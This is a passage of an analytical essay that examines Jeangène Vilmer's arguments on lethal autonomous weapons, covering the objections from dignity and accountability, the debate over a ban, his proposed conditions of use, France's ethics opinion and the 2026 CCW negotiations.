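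Critics can avoid the problem by not treating dignity as absolute. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too, and that the concept is ambiguous. She advises opponents to draw on several types of objection. A critic who took this advice could agree that the LAWS strike is better than the bombing of Aleppo, and still count the loss of dignity against using LAWS when the alternative was expected to kill about as many people. Vilmer's examples do not refute that position. His remaining objection is that dignity is vague, which Sharkey partly accepts.

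### Sparrow's published argument and the reply to it

Sparrow's 2016 article is more cautious than the view Vilmer reports. He grants that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually admit, at least against ships, tanks and aircraft in a limited area. He also grants that it may be more plausible to see the robot as a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom she will kill. If she can still have a relation of respect with those people, it is hard to see why a commander who launches a LAWS cannot. This argument comes close to Vilmer's point about functional autonomy.

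Sparrow then objects to what using the weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the person's humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and he argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt. He admits that this reliance on convention makes the case weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it can still support a treaty that treats the weapons as evil in themselves.

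Jenkins and Purves reply that the distinction between LAWS and accepted weapons is illusory and so cannot justify a moral difference. They add that if an army is allowed to send soldiers, but a LAWS would kill fewer civilians, sending the LAWS is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. Vilmer made a similar point in 2022 when he asked about the dignity of the victims a robot would have spared.

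Vilmer comes closest to Sparrow's argument from convention when he remarks that people in Pakistan felt a particular indignation at drone strikes, which a machine seemed to carry out though a human pulled the trigger. The French *Terminator Ethics* calls the reaction to drones visceral and largely irrational, since a missile from a piloted aircraft, or from a cruiser 1,500 kilometres away, is no different. For Sparrow, though, shared feeling is part of what makes the act disrespectful. The rule about respecting corpses holds even though the dead feel nothing. The weakness of his argument is that conventions change and seem to matter little compared with lives. If a LAWS would spare a family that a bomb would kill, public distaste for robots is a poor reason to drop the bomb. Sparrow has since extended the argument from weapons to "autonomous military operations" in *Robots and Respect Revisited*.

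### The responsibility gap

If a LAWS is only a tool, somebody must be using it, and that person should answer for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that machines that learn open a "responsibility gap", and Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Sparrow's premise is that a state can fight justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and he finds nobody who can do so when such a machine kills. The programmers cannot foresee everything that a machine which learns and chooses will do, and they may have warned its users of this. The commander's order does not determine which targets the machine will select. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

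The argument depends on how independent the machine is. If its users can predict what it will do, they are responsible in the ordinary way. Sparrow conceded in 2016 that the responsibility gap probably requires a richer kind of autonomy than some of the weapons then in development would have.

In 2012 Jeangène Vilmer considered much the same candidates for responsibility and was almost as pessimistic. He ruled out the robot because it is not an agent, so deterrence and rehabilitation cannot apply to it. He assessed the commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. He thought a conviction unlikely because nobody can stop a fully autonomous robot at the last moment or punish it afterwards. He also considered the manufacturer and the civilian programmer,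 who might have forgotten to write the code for surrender. Blaming them would be fair only if they had been negligent, and convicting them would require proof of intent, which seemed hard to find. He saw no convincing answer yet, and expected one to emerge only from the first "crimes" by robots.

A more basic problem with command responsibility is that it makes a superior answer for someone else's crime, and a machine does not commit crimes. But no special doctrine is needed to hold a commander responsible if she deliberately sends a robot to massacre a village, because she has committed murder herself, with the robot as her weapon.

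By 2014 Vilmer was more confident, writing that responsibility would be more complicated to establish but not impossible. The state could answer for its decision to deploy the weapon, and the French text adds the "individual criminal responsibility" of the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer and, under certain conditions, the commander. The English *Terminator Ethics* drops the word "criminal". Neither version explains whether or how he had resolved the problem of intent.

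In 2021, Jeangène Vilmer supported his view by quoting Marco Sassòli, who had said in 2014 that a machine's capacity to decide does not "break the causal chain allowing attribution and responsibility". He added that responsibility is already diluted when a plane crashes on autopilot or a self-driving car has an accident. The same article quotes President Emmanuel Macron, who opposed LAWS because they would "abolish all accountability". He and Macron did not necessarily disagree, since Jeangène Vilmer was discussing partially autonomous weapons there, an easier case than the fully autonomous robots he had discussed in 2012. In 2022, however, he applied the autopilot analogy to LAWS in general.

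### Who pays and who goes to prison

"Responsibility" covers at least three things here, and Vilmer's answers do not secure them equally.

| Kind | Who answers | What someone has to show | How far Vilmer's answers secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state that used the weapon | The attack was the state's and broke its obligations | Largely |
| Civil liability | A state, army or company, usually in money | Typically a fault or defect that caused the harm | In principle |
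| Criminal guilt | An individual | That person's guilty state of mind | Only where someone meant or knowingly risked the harm |

Sassòli's causal chain works best for states. A state answers for what its armed forces do, and generally nobody has to prove that a particular officer intended it, though lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks IHL at all. Vilmer blurred the distinction between state and individual responsibility in 2012, when he wrote of convicting a programmer of an "internationally wrongful act", a term lawyers use for the acts of states.

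The autopilot analogy mainly supports civil liability. After a crash, investigators look for the cause, and the airline or the manufacturer may have to compensate the families, even if no prosecutor can convict anyone. Such claims are much harder to bring in war, where the family of a dead civilian may have to sue an enemy state that holds all the records and invokes immunity.

Neither argument helps much in establishing criminal guilt. Suppose a commander sends a LAWS into a valley to destroy tanks, and it hits a tractor pulling a trailer full of refugees. If she knew the refugees were there and wanted them dead, a court could convict her. If tests had shown that the weapon often mistakes tractors for tanks, she was reckless, but international courts have not always agreed on whether recklessness is enough. If the weapon had passed every test, probably nobody is guilty. The causal chain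 is unbroken in all three cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Nathan Wood's 2026 argument that the attack is always the commander's has the same limit, because a court would still need to know her state of mind.

An innocent accident of this kind is not new, since a bomb with a broken fin could kill the same refugees. But a LAWS also makes choices that soldiers used to make. At the 2016 meeting, Neha Jain of the University of Minnesota played down the unpredictability of machines by remarking that "Every human is a wild card". Humans are indeed unpredictable, but a court can try a soldier who shoots a man with his hands raised. If a machine shoots him, what would have been a crime may be treated as a malfunction.

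Jenkins and Purves reverse the point in their notes. They cite Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser's argument that societies exploit soldiers by placing moral responsibility on vulnerable people, and suggest that machines could relieve soldiers of that responsibility. This would benefit the soldiers, but not the people they would otherwise have shot.

In *Réguler les robots tueurs, plutôt que les interdire*, Müller and Simpson go further than Vilmer and argue that autonomous weapons make it easier to hold people to account for war crimes. That is plausible if the weapons record what they detect and do. A log could show that a commander had ignored a warning, but it could not establish criminal intent if she had none.

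Somebody also has to release the log. In *Tuer sans décider* (2026), the French engineer Moudden largely restates Sparrow's argument but adds a case that shows how evidence can be insufficient. In 2021 a UN panel described a Turkish loitering munition that may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020 without a link to its operator. The manufacturer denied that its weapon chose targets by itself, and nothing made public since has settled the matter. The fighters may well have been lawful targets. If they had been civilians, a claim against the state behind the attack would not have depended on whether a person or the software selected them, but a prosecutor looking for someone to charge would have needed to know.

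## His case against a ban and his conditions for use, 2014 to 2022

Vilmer has argued against a ban on LAWS since 2014 and has instead proposed conditions for their use. Many people who accept the objections from dignity or responsibility conclude that states should ban these weapons before armies come to depend on them.

### Why he opposed a ban in advance

Campaigners for a ban often cited the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, which grew out of pressure from non-governmental organisations. In *Terminator Ethics* Vilmer replied that there was already evidence that mines broke the rule of distinction, but no evidence yet on whether LAWS would. Some opponents therefore appealed to precaution, arguing that states should not develop a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. He thought supporters of LAWS could appeal to precaution just as well, because a ban would lead to more civilian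 deaths if the machines turned out to spare more civilians than soldiers do. In his view, nobody could yet know which side was right.

He also had practical objections to a ban. A treaty binds only the states that sign it, and he thought the greatest threat probably came from armed groups, which would not sign. Inspectors would find it hard to check compliance. He expected states to disobey a ban, and thought a treaty that states ignore is bad for the law in general. Civilian and military robots share much of their technology, so a ban might hold back useful civilian products.

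A precedent that Jeangène Vilmer himself mentions counts against the argument from lack of evidence. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first issued in October 2025, counts that ban among the most successful because states acted before the weapons reached the battlefield. Jeangène Vilmer could answer that everyone knew what a blinding laser would do to a person's eyes, while the effect of LAWS on civilians is exactly what people dispute. That is a fair answer, but waiting for evidence has a drawback that he had described in 2012: it is hard to know what to forbid before a technology is in use, and probably too late afterwards, because buyers want it. His 2014 article uses only the first half of this dilemma.

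The record of the mine treaty weakens his claim about disobedience. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and India had not joined the treaty when he wrote about it in 2012, yet the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since states adopted it, so a ban can evidently do good without the great powers. He also notes in the same paper that the bans on antipersonnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop states from developing mines against vehicles or lasers against equipment. Those products are military rather than civilian, but they suggest that a narrow ban need not prevent the development of a whole technology.

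In 2014, campaigners wanted to ban any weapon that attacked without "meaningful human control". An operator has such control when they know about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the strike, rather than just pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Vilmer thought the phrase too vague to win the consensus a ban would need, and compared it with the concepts of just-war theory, such as just cause and last resort. But proportionality is just as vague and has been binding law for decades, so vagueness does not make a rule useless, though it does make it harder to agree on and apply.

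### O'Connell's case for a ban

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, rejects the weighing of consequences on which Vilmer relies. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she argues that the prohibition of force, the right to life and the basic principles of IHL rest on natural law, meaning moral principles that no treaty or clever interpretation can weaken. She thinks LAWS already violate these principles, and that a ban would mainly make this plain to the people who build and buy the weapons.

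She has two replies to the argument that machines may respect the laws of war better than soldiers. She argues first that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. A programmer might specify members of ISIS as targets, and the weapon might "learn" to attack protesters in Iran, whom the Iranian government also calls terrorists. She also argues that good conduct in battle does not matter if the weapon had no right to use force. The Arkin test omits this second point because it measures only how a machine fights. A LAWS guarding a tense border might fire on a foreign patrol that had strayed across it, hit only soldiers, and still start a war that no government wanted.

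Some critics call a ban pointless because states would ignore it. O'Connell replies that those states would be breaking the law and that new technology is no defence. She is right, but Vilmer worried that a ban would not change what states do, and the record of the mine treaty is a better reply to that worry than her argument.

Her argument also assumes a weapon whose learning can override any limits its programmers set. The French Defence Ethics Committee rejected nearly the same kind of weapon. The argument from unpredictability is much weaker against a machine whose rules stay fixed. For such a machine, she relies mainly on a commander's duty to oversee attacks and on the machine's lack of a conscience, which is close to the dignity objection.

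### Two risks he takes seriously

In 2016, Vilmer thought it unproven that machines would make governments more willing to go to war, perhaps without asking parliament, since a war would still carry economic and strategic risks. By 2022, he counted this concern among the most serious arguments against LAWS.

He worries most about swarms of hundreds or thousands of weapons that coordinate to overwhelm a defence. When China asked at the 2016 meeting how anyone could face tens of thousands of LAWS, Dan Saxon of Leiden University replied, "We cannot." A swarm may also surprise its own side, because it organises itself without a controller, as Vilmer pointed out in 2012. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm well enough to obey the law, and wants limits on how many attacks an autonomous weapon may make. Oddly, the conditions Vilmer drew up in 2016 include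 no limit on numbers.

### The eight conditions and the column of refugees

Vilmer set out those conditions in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* as a possible non-binding code of conduct. Several of them spare the machine difficult judgements. For example, if it may attack only objects that are military by nature, it has to recognise a tank or an anti-aircraft battery, but not decide whether an ambulance has lost its protection because fighters are using it. Read literally, this condition also rules out attacks aimed at people, since the law applies the phrase "by nature" to objects. Vilmer does not state this explicitly, but it would remove the need for much of the argument about whether machines can recognise the wounded.

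The 2016 code relies on limits of place and time and on keeping the weapons out of cities, but Jeangène Vilmer had been far more sceptical about such limits in 2012. One proposal then was to let a robot fire only inside a set area, called a "kill box". He objected that the situation could change between the robot's launch and its arrival. A column of refugees might pass close to the target, and the expected harm to them might make the attack unlawful even if the robot stayed inside its box. He also doubted that armies could keep robots away from civilians, because modern wars mix civilians and fighters, and he thought it illusory to expect industry to limit a weapon's range.

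In between, *Terminator Ethics* had raised the refugees again and said the simple answer was to control the context in which the weapon is deployed. The table applies each of the eight conditions to a LAWS sent to destroy a tank in a desert.

| Condition in the 2016 code | Does it protect refugees who reach the tank after launch? |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | No. The tank is still a tank |
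| Use LAWS only in settings such as the sea, air, space or desert, never in cities | It makes an encounter less likely, but refugees cross deserts |
| Keep a human able to halt the attack | Yes, if the link works and somebody notices them |
| Limit how long and where the weapon operates | It lowers the odds |
| In doubt, hold fire and consult the commander | Only if the weapon detects that something is wrong |
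| Record what the weapon does | No, though it helps an investigation |
| Train operators and commanders in IHL | Indirectly, if they choose the time and place better |
| Use autonomy only where humans cannot decide themselves | No, and it may mean that nobody can intervene |

The rule about doubt looks promising, but to apply it the weapon has to notice the refugees and treat them as a reason to stop. That brings back the kind of recognition that the limit on targets was supposed to make unnecessary. (An enemy could also stage surprises to paralyse the weapon, as Vilmer admitted.)

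He describes the problem as a tank that ceases to be a military objective because of its location. Strictly, a tank beside a column of refugees remains a military objective, but attacking it may become unlawful because the harm to the refugees would be excessive. The difference matters because the attack's lawfulness then depends on proportionality, the rule he thought machines were worst at applying. Choosing only obvious targets makes distinction easier, but someone else must still judge proportionality, and there may be nobody to do so after launch.

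Controlling the context therefore depends on forecasting. The ICRC holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. How feasible this is depends heavily on how long the weapon is active. In an invented example where columns of refugees pass through the area at random, once every 50 hours on average, the chance that one arrives while the weapon is active is about 1% over half an hour and about 62% over two days. A weapon hunting submarines in deep water has almost no risk of meeting refugees for as long as its batteries last.

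The 2014 answer should not have been called "simple". It works where civilians are absent or where the weapon acts almost at once, but not for a weapon that waits for days over land.

### A veto needs a link

Two of the eight conditions are in tension. One is that humans must be able to halt an attack, which requires a connection to the weapon. The last accepts autonomy where humans cannot decide, and one of Vilmer's examples is a breakdown in communication. The code therefore permits a weapon to act alone when an enemy jams its signal, even though nobody can then stop it.

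Vilmer noticed part of the problem. In a footnote to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* he wrote that the veto implies a permanent connection, which is "counter-intuitive" because autonomy is meant to keep the weapon working despite interference. He concluded that LAWS should and probably would keep a human on the loop. This preserves the veto, but the risk of losing the link can then no longer justify autonomy. If the weapon must stop when the link fails, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, and LAWS lose one of the military advantages he had claimed for them.

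His other example, a lack of time, fits better. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and an officer can still switch them off if they start firing at the wrong targets. But the veto may come too late to stop the first shot. In 2012 he had observed that some defensive systems already reacted too fast for anyone to interfere, and that people use an off switch only after something has gone wrong.

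The French committee later resolved the conflict in favour of control, recommending mechanisms such as emergency deactivation or self-destruction if communication is lost. The ICRC similarly asks for human supervision as far as feasible and for weapons that otherwise destroy or disable themselves. How much control such a mechanism provides depends on its timing, since a weapon that shuts down ten seconds after losing contact is under much closer control than one that shuts down after ten hours.

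### Article 36, doubted and then trusted

Vilmer's view of legal reviews changed just as markedly. In 2012 he listed three difficulties with Article 36. It does not cover surveillance equipment that is armed later, such as the Predator drones that the United States fitted with Hellfire missiles after September 2001, and its interpretation is complex. Above all, it was unclear whether it bound states outside the Protocol, among them the United States, Israel, India and Turkey. The United States conducted reviews, but he saw no sign that it would reject a useful weapon whose legality was doubtful.

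Two years later he called the law the first safeguard. He wrote that it was useless to fear weapons that could not respect IHL, because they "would simply not enter service" (translated from the French). He argued that Article 36 reviews would stop them and that no army would want a weapon that killed too many civilians. His article does not return to the three difficulties. By 2016 he could point out that nearly every state in Geneva accepted the reviews, but their acceptance doesn't answer his own point about useful weapons of doubtful legality.

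Antipersonnel mines, his own example of an unlawful weapon, are evidence against the forecast. Armies kept them for decades because they were useful, including for twenty years after states adopted Article 36 in 1977. Self-interest restrains an army that needs the goodwill of the people it is fighting among, but it does little to restrain one that does not care about their goodwill.

The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if its software changes how it selects targets. A weapon that kept learning in the field could therefore change in ways its approval did not cover. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for international limits, partly because states disagree about what the existing law requires. Outsiders cannot easily check whether any army has fielded an unlawful LAWS, since the state that wants the weapon also reviews it and may keep the result secret.

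### What France rejected and what it allowed

In April 2021 the French defence ministry published the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. Vilmer explained it in English that June, but it is the committee's opinion, not his alone.

The committee rejected LAWS for the French forces, defining them narrowly as weapons that can change their own rules, but supported research into how to fight an enemy who uses them. It considered partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS) acceptable under certain conditions. Commanders can assign these weapons tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space.

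According to Jeangène Vilmer, commanders must set the target, limits and rules of engagement for each mission. A PALWS may not give another PALWS a new mission unless a human approves it, and what it learns on a mission may not be used to program new tasks without human involvement. The committee also asked for trained personnel, a way to abort a mission and a full legal review whenever a weapon gains decision-making autonomy. He lists the American drone warship Sea Hunter among existing weapons that might count as PALWS.

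The apparent reversal in his position comes mostly from the new terms. In 2014 he argued against banning LAWS, and in 2021 he explained why France found them unacceptable. But the same weapon can fall under different terms in the two years. For example, an officer might send a drone to search a stretch of desert for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. Nobody supervises the drone, and it adapts to what it sees but cannot alter its orders. It is a LAWS by his 2014 definition, but it would normally be a PALWS by the committee's, provided that it has the required safeguards and its commander has assessed the situation.

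Much of what he defended in 2014 therefore survived in 2021 under another name. So Florence Parly, then defence minister, was not ruling out that drone when she said in May 2021 that France "will always say no to killer robots". The committee's rejection did not amount to support for a treaty either. Vilmer wrote that nearly everyone agreed on keeping human control, and that they disagreed about whether to ban LAWS preventively.

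### Cities, recent use and the 2026 talks

Vilmer predicted in 2014, and again in 2022, that LAWS would be of very little use in cities, because killing civilians by accident loses the "hearts and minds" of the population. Two of his examples were a British missile that the defence ministry had modified for Afghanistan so that an operator chose the target, and SWORDS, an armed ground robot that the US Army withdrew in Iraq after it behaved dangerously. SWORDS was remote-controlled, so it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Both examples also come from wars against insurgents. An army fighting another army street by street may care less about local opinion and more about the enemy jamming its drones.

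So far the evidence is mixed. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human who can intervene. This is very close to Vilmer's code. However, the ICRC's definition is wider than his and includes ships' automatic guns and mines, which it treats as an exception to this restraint. The ICRC also says armies are starting to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations, notably with loitering munitions. Its *Une opportunité unique de prévenir la mise au point d’armes autonomes inacceptables*, from August 2026, says autonomous weapons are spreading rapidly. It adds that even today's most technologically advanced wars have brought mass destruction rather than better results for civilians, though it does not attribute this to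 autonomous weapons in particular.

The drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024 departed from the code more clearly, since they attacked people without human oversight. The attack in Libya in 2020 may have done the same. Neither case shows that LAWS have become useful in cities full of civilians, so his forecast has not been refuted. But the reason he gave for it applies only to some wars.

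The ICRC's proposed rules overlap heavily with his. It would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, limit where and for how long they operate, and keep them away from civilians. But it wants these rules in a binding treaty, which would also ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. It asked states to begin negotiating one at the CCW review conference in November 2026.

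Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By half past three on the last morning, the text instead had states "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. Løvold plainly favours a treaty and also blames the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

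Vilmer had called a ban illusory because powerful states would oppose it, and on the CCW he has been right for a decade. But he was wrong about other countries, expecting in 2016 that the pool of states that might support a ban would shrink. Fourteen states supported one then, and by 2022 he was counting about thirty. In 2026 the majority wanted a binding protocol, which need not be a total ban but would still go further than his voluntary code. He appears to have made no public statement on the subject since 2022.

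Russia's veto also does not show whether a treaty would be a good idea, because under the CCW's consensus rule one state can stop any text. States that want binding rules can negotiate them elsewhere, as they did for antipersonnel mines. Vilmer warned in 2016 that campaigners would try to take the subject out of the CCW, and Løvold now says they will have to.
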